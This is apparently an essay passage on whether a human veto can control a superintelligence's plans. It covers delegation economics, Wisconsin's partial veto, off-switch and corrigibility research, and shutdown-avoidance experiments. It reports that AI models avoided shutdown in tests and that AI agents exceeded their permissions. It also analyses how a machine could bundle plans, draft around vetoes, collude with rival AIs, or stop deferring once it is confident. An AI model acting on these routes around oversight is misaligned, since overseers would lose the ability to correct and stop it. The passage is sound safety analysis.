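Under a bare veto, a committee that wants to change one bad detail in a superintelligence's plan has to refuse the whole plan and hope for a better one. A right to amend would let it change that detail and keep the rest. But Bostrom advised against letting the reviewer adjust the details, and in some models, people who depend on an expert do better by giving up the right to change what the expert proposes.

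### The case against amending

People who amend a plan may spoil it if they know less than its author. Suppose the plan to turn part of the Sahara into forest leaves a strip of bare sand every few kilometres as a firebreak. A committee member who doesn't realise what the strips are for thinks they are ugly and has trees planted on them. The machine could explain the strips if anyone asked, but nobody will ask about all ten thousand details of the plan. If the committee had mistakenly rejected the plan, the desert would have stayed as it was. Instead, it has approved a plan that the machine never recommended, and the forest burns down.

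A right to amend may also change what the expert is willing to reveal. In 1987 the political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel used this idea to explain why members of the US House of Representatives vote to restrict their own right to amend bills. Since the 1880s, the House has often voted on bills under special rules that limit or forbid amendments, and a majority has to agree to each of these rules.

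In Gilligan and Krehbiel's explanation, a committee that has studied a subject knows more than the chamber does and wants something slightly different. If the chamber can amend the committee's bill, it will use whatever the bill reveals to move the law towards its own wishes. The committee then has a reason to be vague and less reason to study the subject. A rule against amendments lets the committee benefit from what it knows, and the chamber gets a better-informed law in return. The chamber has to commit to this rule before it sees the bill, because afterwards it will want to make changes.

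A superintelligence might need little encouragement to study a subject, but it would still have a reason to be vague if its aims differed from those of the people who could rewrite its plans.

### What an expert's advice is worth

Economists have a standard example that quantifies this. Suppose an AI controls a city's cooling with a dial. The best setting for the human depends on the coming weather, which only the AI can predict. As far as she knows, every setting from 0 to 1 is equally likely to be best. The AI always wants the dial set above her best setting by a fixed amount b, called its bias, and she knows b. Her loss is the square of the distance between the actual setting and the best one, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad for her as an error of 0.1.

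If she decides without advice, she should choose 0.5, and her average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If the AI decides, it always sets the dial b too high, and her loss is b².

If she has the right to amend, the AI's proposal is only advice, because she can replace it with any setting she likes. Suppose b is 0.1, so the AI wants a setting 0.1 above the one that is best for her. If she believed the AI's number, it would name a setting 0.1 too high. If she subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, it would add 0.2 instead, and so on until she could learn nothing from its exact numbers. The AI can still credibly tell her something less precise. It says "low" when the best setting is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above, and she chooses the midpoint of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the best setting is exactly 0.3, the AI would like 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints, so it has no reason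 to lie. Her average squared error is 0.031.

That is much better than deciding alone, but if she let the AI decide, her loss would be only 0.010. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) showed that, fairly generally, someone who depends on a better-informed agent does better to hand over the decision than to keep it and take advice, as long as their conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

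When b is 0.3, the AI gains so much from exaggerating that she can't trust even a report of "low" or "high". Its advice is worthless, and if she decides for herself, her loss is 0.083, as before. Her loss would be 0.090 if she let the AI decide, so she should now keep the decision. The two losses are equal when b is about 0.29.

### Adding a veto to the example

Now suppose the AI proposes a setting and she can only accept or refuse it. If she refuses, the dial stays at 0.5. In Gilligan and Krehbiel's model, when the bias is small and the fallback is well inside the range, her average cost is

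b² + (16/3)b³

With b at 0.1, this is 0.015, so a veto is about twice as good for her as a right to amend, but worse than letting the AI decide.

The extra loss comes from cases where the fallback is slightly too low. Suppose the best setting is 0.55. The AI would like 0.65, but if it proposed this honestly, she would see that the fallback of 0.5 is closer to what she wants and refuse. If she accepted somewhat larger requests, the AI would exaggerate to reach them. So she turns down every moderate increase, and whenever the best setting lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the AI asks for 0.9, the smallest increase she will accept. Her power to refuse makes its proposals less informative and less accurate.

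Dessein likewise found that keeping a veto typically leaves its holder worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, made different assumptions and found that a veto beats delegation however far apart the two sides are, provided it deters the agent from proposing poor projects that he would otherwise have pursued. The dial example leaves out this benefit because the dial always has some setting worth choosing. Discouraging bad plans is a large part of what people want from a veto over a superintelligence.

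The economist Tymofiy Mylovanov showed in 2008 that if people can choose the fallback in advance, a veto can achieve whatever they could with more elaborate rules about what the agent may do, leaving aside payments. In the dial example with b at 0.1, the best fallback is 0.9. The AI then gets its way whenever it wants a setting of 0.9 or less. When it wants more, she refuses and the dial goes to 0.9, the middle of the range where the best setting must lie.

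| Arrangement | Her cost when b is 0.1 | Her cost when b is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| She decides without advice | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| She can amend the AI's proposal | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| The AI decides | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| She has a veto, with the best fallback | 0.009 | 0.054 |

When b is 0.3, the best fallback is 0.7. With a well-chosen fallback, the veto beats every other arrangement in the table at both levels of bias.

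A fallback of 0.9 is bad for the human in most weather and lets the AI get most of what it asks for, just as a bad fallback let the proposer ask for more in the research on school budgets. The human at the dial still benefits, because she does not know the best setting and the AI is free to use what it knows. The school voters in those models already knew what they wanted, so they gained nothing from the board's freedom.

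### Why a superintelligence may not fit

The example assumes a small bias, which is what people would most like to establish about a superintelligence. The loss from delegating grows with the square of the bias, b, and has no upper limit, while the average loss from deciding alone is never more than 0.083.

Suppose people are 99 percent sure that the machine's bias, b, is 0.1, with a 1 percent chance that it is much larger. Delegation is still the better choice if the larger figure is 2, but not if it is 3. A machine with a bias of 3 would want a setting far beyond any that could suit people, whatever the weather. This is roughly what people fear from a superintelligence with the wrong goal, and a small chance of it outweighs the gains from delegation in all the other cases.

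A veto gives some protection here that delegation does not. If the fallback is 0.5, the human can refuse any setting above 1.5 without knowing anything about the weather, because even if the best setting were 1, the fallback would be closer to it. This fits Dessein's exception for extreme conflicts. The protection depends on her being able to recognize an extreme proposal, which is easy with a number on a dial but may be very hard with a plan for the world's farms.

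She also knows the exact size and direction of the AI's bias, and she needs both to choose the fallback of 0.9. Nobody could measure a superintelligence's goals that precisely, and those goals might differ from people's in ways nobody had thought to look for. The models also assume that the AI cannot alter the fallback and that it obeys the answer.

These results are a good reason to doubt that a right to amend is always an improvement, but not to give up the veto. If people had strong evidence that a superintelligence nearly shared their aims, they would lose little by leaving its plans unamended. Without that evidence, they have more to fear from a bad plan than from spoiling a good one. It is then useful to ask whether they can get some of the benefits of amending without rewriting plans they do not understand.

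### Striking out parts of a plan

The smallest step beyond a bare veto is to let people reject a plan item by item. This directly addresses bundling, since the veto holder could keep the malaria cure and strike out the machine's permanent control of the power stations. With thirty separate items, she could also choose among about a billion versions of the plan, so her answer could carry up to 30 bits of information instead of one.

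The machine can anticipate this. If it proposed the cure only to get the power stations, it may now propose neither. It could also write the plan so that the cure does not work without the power stations, so humans could not safely strike them out.

The effect of an item veto depends heavily on how small an item can be, as Wisconsin's experience shows. The state's constitution lets the governor approve a spending bill "in whole or in part". According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, Wisconsin is the only state where governors can partially veto spending bills by striking out words and numbers.

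In 2023 the governor, Tony Evers, proposed to let school districts raise an extra $350 per pupil in the first year and $650 in the second, with further increases in line with inflation. The legislature allowed $325 in each of the two years and no automatic increases after that. Its bill applied to "the 2023–24 school year and the 2024–25 school year". Evers struck out words and digits until the dates read 2023–2425, so the measure covered 402 years instead of two.

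The legislature had refused a lasting increase, and the governor obtained one using only the power to delete. The state senate voted to override him, but the assembly did not vote, so the change became law.

Opponents argued in court that 402 years cannot be a "part" of two years, and that a ban on creating new words by deleting letters should also cover creating new numbers by deleting digits. In *Jeffery A. LeMieux v. Tony Evers* (2025), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments by four votes to three. Under the court's earlier decisions, what remains after a deletion must be a complete and workable law on the same subject as the original bill, and the remaining text met that test. The majority accepted that a 400-year change was "significant and attention-grabbing", but held that the constitution does not limit a partial veto by how much it changes policy. It described the governor's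 role as "quasi-legislative".

People who can delete small enough pieces of a text can use deletion to write something new. A sentence of twenty words allows over a million different deletions. Nearly all of them leave nonsense, but the person deleting needs only one that says what he wants. A superintelligence's plan might run to thousands of pages, and a patient reader could find the words in it for almost any short instruction. People who could strike out single words would therefore have, in effect, a right to amend, with all its dangers, and the result might be a plan that neither humans nor the superintelligence had examined.

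Both parties have used the power this way. Evers' Republican predecessor, Scott Walker, turned a one-year pause on certain school referendums into a 1,000-year one (Redman, 2026, *Wisconsin voters pass two of three constitutional amendments*). Voters had narrowed the partial veto twice since 1990, and in November 2026 they narrowed it again, with 51 percent voting to stop governors from using it to create or increase taxes and fees.

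Each of these limits forbids a trick that some governor had already used, just as the programmers forbid heroin and then cocaine. A proposal that legislators were circulating in 2025 looks sounder. It would let the governor strike out only whole sections of a bill or reduce amounts of money. Under that rule, Evers could have kept or removed the two-year increase, but not turned it into anything else.

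A veto over a superintelligence could follow the same principle. People would strike out whole sections, and the machine would have to predict what the shortened plan would do and submit it again for a final yes or no. If the Sahara committee struck out the firebreaks, it would learn about the fires before it approved the forest. Somebody still has to decide where each section ends, and if the machine decides, it can put the cure and the power stations in the same section. The court pointed out that Wisconsin's legislators can also draft their bills with the governor's veto in mind, and a superintelligence would be much better at this.

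### Giving reasons and choosing from a menu

A veto holder could be allowed to explain her refusals. In the earlier example of a plan made of ten switches, a refusal without a reason rules out one of the 1,024 possible plans. If she can say that the third switch must be off, she rules out 512.

Reasons also help prevent near copies of a rejected plan. A machine told that "nobody may be drugged without consent" has less room to misread her than one that knows only that she refused heroin. But her reasons help only as far as the machine is willing or forced to use them. The Matthews model of veto threats implies that when the two sides' aims conflict, her explanation, however long, can do no more than determine which of two proposals the machine makes. A hostile machine could even use her reasons against her, since they reveal which features of a plan she notices.

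Designers could make the veto holder's reasons binding by forbidding the machine to resubmit any plan with a feature she had objected to. Someone other than the machine would have to judge whether a new plan had that feature, and a badly worded objection could rule out good plans for years.

Humans could also require the machine to offer several plans at once. Choosing one of sixteen plans conveys up to four bits of information. People can often tell which of two things they prefer even when they could not have described either in advance. They may also see a better plan than the one the machine would have proposed alone.

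However, the AI can easily evade a requirement to offer more plans. In the earlier city example, the human wants 3 degrees of cooling, the AI wants 10, and a refusal means no cooling. With one proposal, the AI gets 6. If the rules require two, it can offer 6 and 20, and she will still choose 6. If they require five plans spaced evenly from 2 to 10 degrees, she can choose 2 or 4 and end up only 1 degree from her ideal. This improvement depends on the spacing rule, which works only when plans can be placed on a scale, and nobody could say what five evenly spaced plans for world agriculture would look like.

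If a machine wants to help but is unsure what people like, the best small addition is probably a menu of plans. The machine would offer plans that differ in the ways it was unsure about, so a single choice by people would answer several of its questions.

### Rival proposers

The menu of plans would be harder to rig if different machines wrote them. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have very powerful AI by using many separate systems for limited tasks, without building a single machine that runs everything. Several systems could design competing solutions to a problem and others could criticise them before people chose one, so no single system would have a monopoly on proposals.

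How much competing proposals help depends on what the rival AIs want. Suppose a second AI in the hot city wants the city 4 degrees warmer, while the first still wants it 10 degrees cooler. The human wants it 3 degrees cooler and picks whichever proposal is closer to that. If the first AI proposes 6 degrees of cooling, the second can win with 0.5, so the first comes down to 5, and the second goes up to 1.5. They keep moving closer to 3 until both propose it, so she gets exactly the cooling she wants even though neither AI wants that amount.

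If the second AI wants 8 degrees of cooling, the competition may achieve nothing. When one of them proposes 6, the other has no reason to offer less, because it also prefers 6 to anything lower. Similar aims are enough to produce this result, even if the two AIs never communicate or make a deal.

Designers could instead reward each AI for having its plan chosen. Both AIs would then offer 3, even if they would otherwise have wanted more. But this has the same drawback as training on approval, because the plan that looks best to the judge wins.

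Rival machines also give some protection against a single bad one. If each had a 20 percent chance of proposing the plan that people would like best, at least one of five would propose it 67 percent of the time. This assumes they fail independently, which is unlikely if one company trained them all on similar data.

Drexler thought builders could prevent collusion by giving the systems different knowledge, training and tasks, and by limiting communication between them. Yudkowsky warned that superintelligences might cooperate against the people who set them to compete, and his warning applies most strongly to systems that can model one another well. Drexler's precautions seem more promising for only moderately superhuman AIs, and they have to be in place before any one system becomes much more powerful than the rest.

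### Asking for a plan

None of these additions guarantees that the machine will propose anything on a subject people care about. A committee that wants a cure for malaria can strike items from a plan for telescopes, explain its objections, and choose among sixteen telescope plans from four machines, and still receive no proposal about malaria.

A right to request a plan deals with this directly. It is a modest directing power, because the machine still writes the plan and the committee can still refuse it. In the hot city example, the human could ask for a plan that cools the city by 3 degrees. If the machine had to comply, she would get 3 degrees of cooling whether its own ideal was 10, 4 or −2. When its ideal was −2, a veto alone got her no cooling.

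The European Parliament has a weak version of this right. It normally cannot introduce laws, but it can ask the European Commission to propose one, and the Commission has to give its reasons if it declines. Requiring a superintelligence to answer such requests would be useful even if it did not have to comply. If it had to say whether it could cure malaria and why it had not offered to, people would at least learn what they were missing, provided it told the truth.

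People can request only what they have thought of, and a request leaves most of the details open. The machine might answer a request for a cure with a plan that also gave it control of the power stations, so a right to request works best together with a right to strike out sections. Neither right requires people to design anything, so the two together are less risky than a general right to amend.

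The main objection, raised earlier against any directing power, is that a committee could use it to make its members rulers of everyone else. Giving the two powers to different bodies would reduce this danger. For example, an elected assembly might make the requests while a committee held only the veto.

### When people edit an AI's plan

Some of these questions can already be studied with ordinary AI agents. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or making a credit card payment, in a simulated environment. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried it out one step at a time. The researchers varied whether people were involved in the planning and the execution, and measured how well the tasks went and how much people trusted the results.

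When people corrected flawed plans and caught errors during execution, the tasks went better. But in some tasks, people involved in the planning made the plan worse. This is the danger of the missing firebreaks, and it appeared with an AI that was far from superhuman, on tasks as familiar as booking a flight.

Being involved also didn't teach people when to trust the assistant. He and colleagues think the plans may have misled people by looking plausible even when they were wrong. Editing took considerable mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. The assistant did best when it had a good plan and people stepped in where necessary while it worked. Experienced programmers do something similar when they stop approving each command and instead interrupt their coding agents.

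Whether editing helps overall depends on how often the plans are flawed. Suppose people fix half of the flawed plans they see and spoil one in twenty of the sound ones. If the two kinds of mistake are equally serious, editing does more good than harm only when more than about one plan in eleven is flawed. An early AI assistant's plans would easily exceed that rate. The rate for a superintelligence that shared people's aims would presumably be well below it, so people would do better to leave its plans alone.

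If a superintelligence did not share human goals, a high proportion of its plans might be flawed, but people would fix far fewer than half of the flawed ones. The participants in He and colleagues' study corrected unintended mistakes in tasks that they could have done themselves. If a superintelligence designed a plan to be harmful, removing one harmful step may only make the rest easier to approve.

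## Why would a superintelligence obey a refusal?

A veto works only if the machine submits its plans and abides by the answer. Courts can make a school board respect a vote, but people might have no way to make a superintelligence respect a veto. Most goals also give a machine some reason to resist. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A robot that has to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no fear of death. A machine with a plan for the Sahara has a similar reason to get round a committee that might refuse the plan.

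### The off-switch game

One answer is to build a machine that has a use for the committee's verdict. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a game between a robot and a human that has the structure of a bare veto. The robot has one plan. It can carry out the plan without asking, switch itself off, or propose the plan to the human and wait. If it waits, she can allow the plan or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is best for her, but it isn't sure what that is. She knows whether the plan is good for her, although she couldn't write down all her values for the robot in advance.

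Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 1 to her and a 40 percent chance of being worth -2.

| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan without asking | 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for a human who never makes mistakes | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 |

Waiting is best because she will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot has no reason to prevent a refusal, since a refusal would mean the plan was bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human makes no mistakes, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

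The result depends on the robot treating her answer as evidence. If it thought her refusals were random, waiting for her answer could never improve on the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off.

### Confidence and human error

Now suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6(1 − e) − 0.8e = 0.6 − 1.4e

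Waiting is still better than switching off as long as e is below about 0.43, so a doubtful robot will defer even to a very unreliable human. A confident robot will defer only to a much more reliable one. If it thinks the plan has a 95 percent chance of being good, acting without asking is worth 0.85 and waiting is worth 0.95 − 1.05e, so it will wait only if e is below about 0.095.

| Robot's estimate that the plan is good | Highest error rate at which it waits |
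|---|---|
| 60 percent | 43 percent |
| 95 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 2 percent |
| 99.9 percent | 0.2 percent |

A superintelligence would probably belong near the bottom of this table, where human judges would need to be far more accurate than they are. In one of the debate experiments, people still chose the false statement 42 percent of the time after two AIs had debated the question. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a small child to nursery school with no adult on board. Giving the child an off switch would be reckless, because the car has good information about what it is supposed to do and the child is a poor judge of driving. A superintelligence might see a committee of experts as similarly poor judges of its proposals.

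Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the game to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have. In their version, the value of waiting is the sum of two terms:

- chance the plan is good × chance she allows a good plan × average value of a good plan
- chance the plan is bad × chance she allows a bad plan × average value of a bad plan (a negative number)

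A superintelligence has a reason to act without asking if the person with the veto refuses good plans, but not if she allows bad ones, because it would have carried out those plans anyway. It therefore has no reason to avoid a committee that approves everything.

Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands. A robot that was 95 percent confident in its plan would still do better to wait for a reviewer who caught the same share of bad plans, as long as she refused fewer than about 1.4 percent of good ones. A machine's willingness to submit its plans is therefore poor evidence that the review achieves much. It would have the most reason to bypass a suspicious committee that often refuses good plans.

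*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a model in which a human first sends a robot a signal about her preferences. It proves that if the human makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about what she wants.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the machine as doubtful as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than its evidence justifies is less useful to the human. They also found that the loss is greater when the robot has more options to choose from, and a superintelligence would have a great many.

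The doubt may not last, either. In the game, the human's answer is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, use those sources to learn what she wants, and then decide what to do. A superintelligence could study people's history, purchases and private messages, and might conclude that it no longer needed to ask.

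### A machine with the wrong goal

People want a veto mainly for the case in which the machine is confident and wrong, but in the off-switch game a confident machine has little reason to wait for a human decision. Disobedience would do people little harm if the machine ignored them only when it was right. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that a machine can sometimes serve imperfectly rational people better by acting on their underlying preferences than by following their literal instructions.

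Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a single programming error can cause this. In his example, a machine is unsure about one feature of a human's values, which has two equally likely forms. A risky action is worth 2 to her under the first form and −50 under the second, while a safer action is worth 1 under both. There is also a 10 percent chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, which would make the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

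The faulty machine thinks the risky action is better than the safe one in both cases, so nothing the human tells it about her values can change its choice. The machine makes her lose 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers her expected result by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2, she would do better not to use it. An off switch doesn't help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey, because the same error makes it think stopping would be a mistake. It is uncertain about her values, as the off-switch game requires, but not about the part it has wrong.

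Carey then supposes that engineers hard-code the machine to stop on command. The human can now order the safe action and switch off any machine that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 to her on average. But if the faulty machine can find a route that avoids the points where she could stop it, it takes that route, and she is no better off than she was without the hard-coding.

Carey concludes that obedience should not depend on the whole machine being free of serious errors. He recommends a small, simple shutdown module with code that people could rigorously check. The module would work even if the rest of the machine was badly wrong. The machine would also need no reason to damage or avoid the module, but he found no satisfactory way to guarantee that.

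### Private information

Even a machine with exactly the right goal may have reason to bypass a human who never makes mistakes, if each of them knows something the other doesn't. In an example from Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files for a user. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. Only the assistant knows whether the code suits old systems or new ones. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

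| | Code for old systems | Code for new systems |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which is worth (−1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1, on average. The user does better if the assistant runs the old code at once and waits only when it has the new code, which is worth (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4, or 1.75, on average.

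Garber and colleagues proved that a machine can always wait without loss if the human knows everything relevant that it knows, and that it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. A superintelligence would usually be much closer to the second case. It could always wait if it could first tell the human everything it had observed, but no committee could take in everything it knew about a plan for the world's farms.

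A partial improvement in what the user knows can make the assistant defer to her less. In another version of the example, she at first sees only whether her system is version 1 or version 2, and the assistant always waits. When she can also see whether version 1 is 1.0 or 1.1, the best arrangement is for the assistant to wait less often, even though she can now judge better. Letting the assistant send her one more message can have the same effect.

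In the file example, insisting on a veto lowers the user's score by 0.75 on average. She might reasonably accept that loss, because she can't be sure that the assistant shares her goal, and a machine like Carey's could cause her a far greater loss. Garber and colleagues also point out that the scores in such a game may leave out some of what people want, so the arrangement with the highest score may not be the best one for them.

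### Building obedience in

In all these games, the machine obeys only when it estimates that obeying is useful. Designers could instead try to build a machine that obeys whatever it estimates. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite the reasons that most goals would give it to resist. They studied the simplest correction, a shutdown button, and set out five requirements. The machine should:

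- shut down when someone presses the button
- not try to prevent anyone from pressing it
- not try to get it pressed
- build other machines only if they will obey the button too
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious way to get a machine to accept shutdown is to reward it for shutting down. But if the reward is too small, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button, and if it is too large, the machine gains by making them press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Likewise, a machine with too large a reward for accepting refusals might submit terrible plans on purpose so that people will reject them.

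The philosopher Stuart Armstrong developed a technique called utility indifference, which adjusts the reward so that the machine always expects the same amount whether or not anyone presses the button. Soares and colleagues proved that a machine built this way shuts down on command and won't give up any reward to change the chance of a press. They also found two serious faults.

One problem is that the machine has no reason to preserve its obedience. If it wrote software to control a fleet of bulldozers, it wouldn't make them stop when someone pressed the shutdown button if doing so were even slightly inconvenient. A superintelligence equally indifferent to refusals might itself wait for the committee's answer while the machines it had built carried on.

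The other fault is that the machine plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to arrange for a press whenever things go badly. Suppose someone tosses a coin, and the machine values heads at 10 and tails at 0. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button after tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The machine counts the cases where the button is pressed as equally good, so it expects 10 and builds the arm.

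In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) go further and propose making shutdown the machine's only final goal. Such a machine would have no reason to resist the off switch. If it became able to press the switch itself, it would do so, which would warn people that it had gained a dangerous ability. The machine might also manipulate people into shutting it down, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that designers can overcome this danger. Their proposal would be more useful as an emergency measure than as a way to make a machine accept one refusal and carry on working.

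*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine several goals in order of priority. Waiting for the human comes first, followed by keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Each goal has so much more weight than the ones below it that no success at the task could make up for failing to wait.

In the original off-switch example, the plan can leave the human better off by at most 1 or worse off by at most 2, so a bonus of more than 2 for waiting would make the robot wait however confident it was and however little it trusted her judgement. Nayebi proved that a machine with his ranked goals always waits in a one-step game, even if the human is irrational or has different information. If the machine learns slightly inaccurate versions of these goals in training, the chance of a failure has an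 upper limit that depends on the size of the errors.

But he also proved that a perfectly corrigible machine can still do harm if the human it defers to approves harmful plans. His guarantee that people will benefit holds only if they refuse whenever the information they have favours refusal, so building in obedience makes their ability to judge plans even more important.

Engineers also have to get such priorities into a real machine, and today's leading models acquire their goals largely through training, not from a written ranking. *The Veto Variable* describes Paul Christiano's more hopeful argument that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training would plausibly make corrigibility a stable result. The evidence from training on approval is a reason for caution, since a machine could learn to look deferential to whoever was scoring it.

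### The Oversight Game

The games so far mostly involve one decision, but a superintelligence would have to decide repeatedly whether to ask. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a series of steps. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act on its own or ask, and the human chooses at the same time whether to trust it or oversee it. She can intervene only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. She can then replace the AI's action or shut the AI down, which is more than a bare veto allows.

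Under certain conditions, the human is provably no worse off whenever the AI gains by acting on its own instead of asking. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give the AI and the human the same score, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. Both then do best by saving oversight for dangerous moments.

In one test, researchers put lava in the way of a simulated agent that had already learned an efficient route across a grid. The simulated overseer could detect lava but had no information about the agent's destination, and it could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. After training, the agent reached its destination without touching the lava, and the two used oversight in about 28 percent of steps.

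A second test used everyday tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The AI learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. However, another language model played the human, and the researchers had specified in advance which steps were risky. The result therefore shows that two models can learn to coordinate, but it is weak evidence of how well people would do.

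A superintelligence would also have to meet the conditions of the proof. Overman and Bayati deliberately give the human no power to stop an AI that chooses not to ask, so her safety depends on the AI having the right incentives. They do allow for small differences. If each side's reward differs from a common one by at most κ per step, the AI's decision to act alone can cost the human no more than

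4κ ÷ (1 − γ)

where γ is the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, the limit is 400κ. A difference too small to notice in any one step could therefore cost her a great deal over a long period.

### Whether machines resist in practice

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks people have overstated the case for expecting a machine to resist shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he accepts that staying switched on helps with most goals considered one at a time. But a machine may have several goals, and some of them, such as respecting people's wishes, may give it reason to stop. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so a machine that pursued them would have reason to let people prevent one.

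He compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. A machine might similarly prefer to carry out its plan unless someone refuses it. One well-known proof that machines will resist shutdown doesn't cover a machine that objects to tampering with the shutdown button, because the proof assumes that machines care only about results.

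The experimental evidence is mixed. Thorstad discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided the shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other reduced its rate to 2 percent.

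Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply, so much of the original resistance may have come from confusion about which instruction mattered more. Thorstad also points out that none of the models would have caused serious harm by continuing.

Developers' incident reports from 2026 show that AI agents have sometimes exceeded their permissions while pursuing a task. Even an agent with no wish to survive can do this if it gives finishing the task more weight than staying within its permissions, whatever rules its developer has published.

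If a superintelligence obeyed only while it doubted its own plans, a good record of obedience would not show that it would keep obeying. In the off-switch example, a robot that is 60 percent sure of its plan will defer to a human who is wrong four times in ten. If the robot becomes 99.9 percent sure, it will ignore her even if she is wrong only once in a hundred. A committee could see a machine obey every refusal for years while it was still learning what people wanted, and then see it stop asking for approval.

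## Is the result a sovereign with a brake or a genie?

A superintelligence that obeys every refusal could be described as a sovereign with a brake, which pursues its own goals until someone stops it, or as something closer to a genie, which does nothing without people's agreement. The description matters because people who believe they have a genie will expect it to cure malaria if they want malaria cured.

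### Four tests

Four questions help distinguish a sovereign with a brake from a genie: who starts an action, who supplies its content, what happens if people stay silent, and whether a refusal stands.

| | Who starts an action | Who supplies its content | If people stay silent | Whether a refusal stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | People | People set the goal, the AI works out the means | Nothing new happens | Yes, if the genie accepts cancellation |
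| Unchecked sovereign | The AI | The AI | The AI acts | Nobody has the right to refuse |
| Sovereign under prior approval | The AI | The AI | The plan waits | Yes, until the AI may resubmit the plan |
| Sovereign under a right of objection | The AI | The AI | The plan goes ahead | Yes, if it comes before the deadline |

A veto makes no difference to who starts an action or who supplies its content. In both respects the machine is still a sovereign.

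The effect of silence depends on the rule. Suppose the machine submits one plan a day and the committee goes away for 30 days without answering. A genie does nothing new, because nobody has given it an order. A sovereign under prior approval also does nothing new, though 30 plans will be waiting when the committee returns. Under a right of objection, where each plan goes ahead unless the committee rejects it within seven days, the machine will have gone ahead with 23 of them.

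How long a refusal lasts depends on the rules for trying again. If the machine is allowed to resubmit the same plan every morning, each refusal delays it by a day.

A sovereign under prior approval therefore resembles a genie in two respects and an unchecked sovereign in the other two. Some of these differences matter more than others, so the even split doesn't settle which one it is closer to.

### The case for a sovereign with a brake

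Yudkowsky calls a genie a task-directed AI. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* defines it as one that follows "human-originated orders", each limited in scope. If someone tells it to paint a car pink, it paints that car and stops. A sovereign under a veto receives no orders. If it offers to paint the car and the owner agrees, both the idea and the reason for it still came from the machine.

In the comments on the article, Yudkowsky said the difference is who thinks about the long run. A genie's users decide which short tasks will lead to the future they want, and the genie carries out those tasks without trying to forecast that future. Under a veto, the machine decides what future its plans should lead to. Suppose its goal is to cover the Sahara with computers. It might propose a port, then a power line, a desalination plant and a law that makes desert land easier to sell. Each could be worth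 having for its own sake. Unless the rules required the machine to disclose its long-range aims, a committee could approve all four without knowing about the computers.

Yudkowsky thought building a genie instead of a sovereign might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". A genie's task ends, and the genie needs only enough power to complete it. If the task is to cure cancer, the designers have to explain what counts as curing it without harming the patients, which may be easier than explaining everything people value. A genie can also check with its users before and during the work.

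A veto gives a sovereign only a version of that last advantage. The machine keeps producing plans for as long as it runs, so its designers must either give it a goal that is safe to pursue without limit or trust the committee to catch every plan that goes wrong. The strongest reason to call the arrangement a sovereign is that its builders would face almost all the problems of building one.

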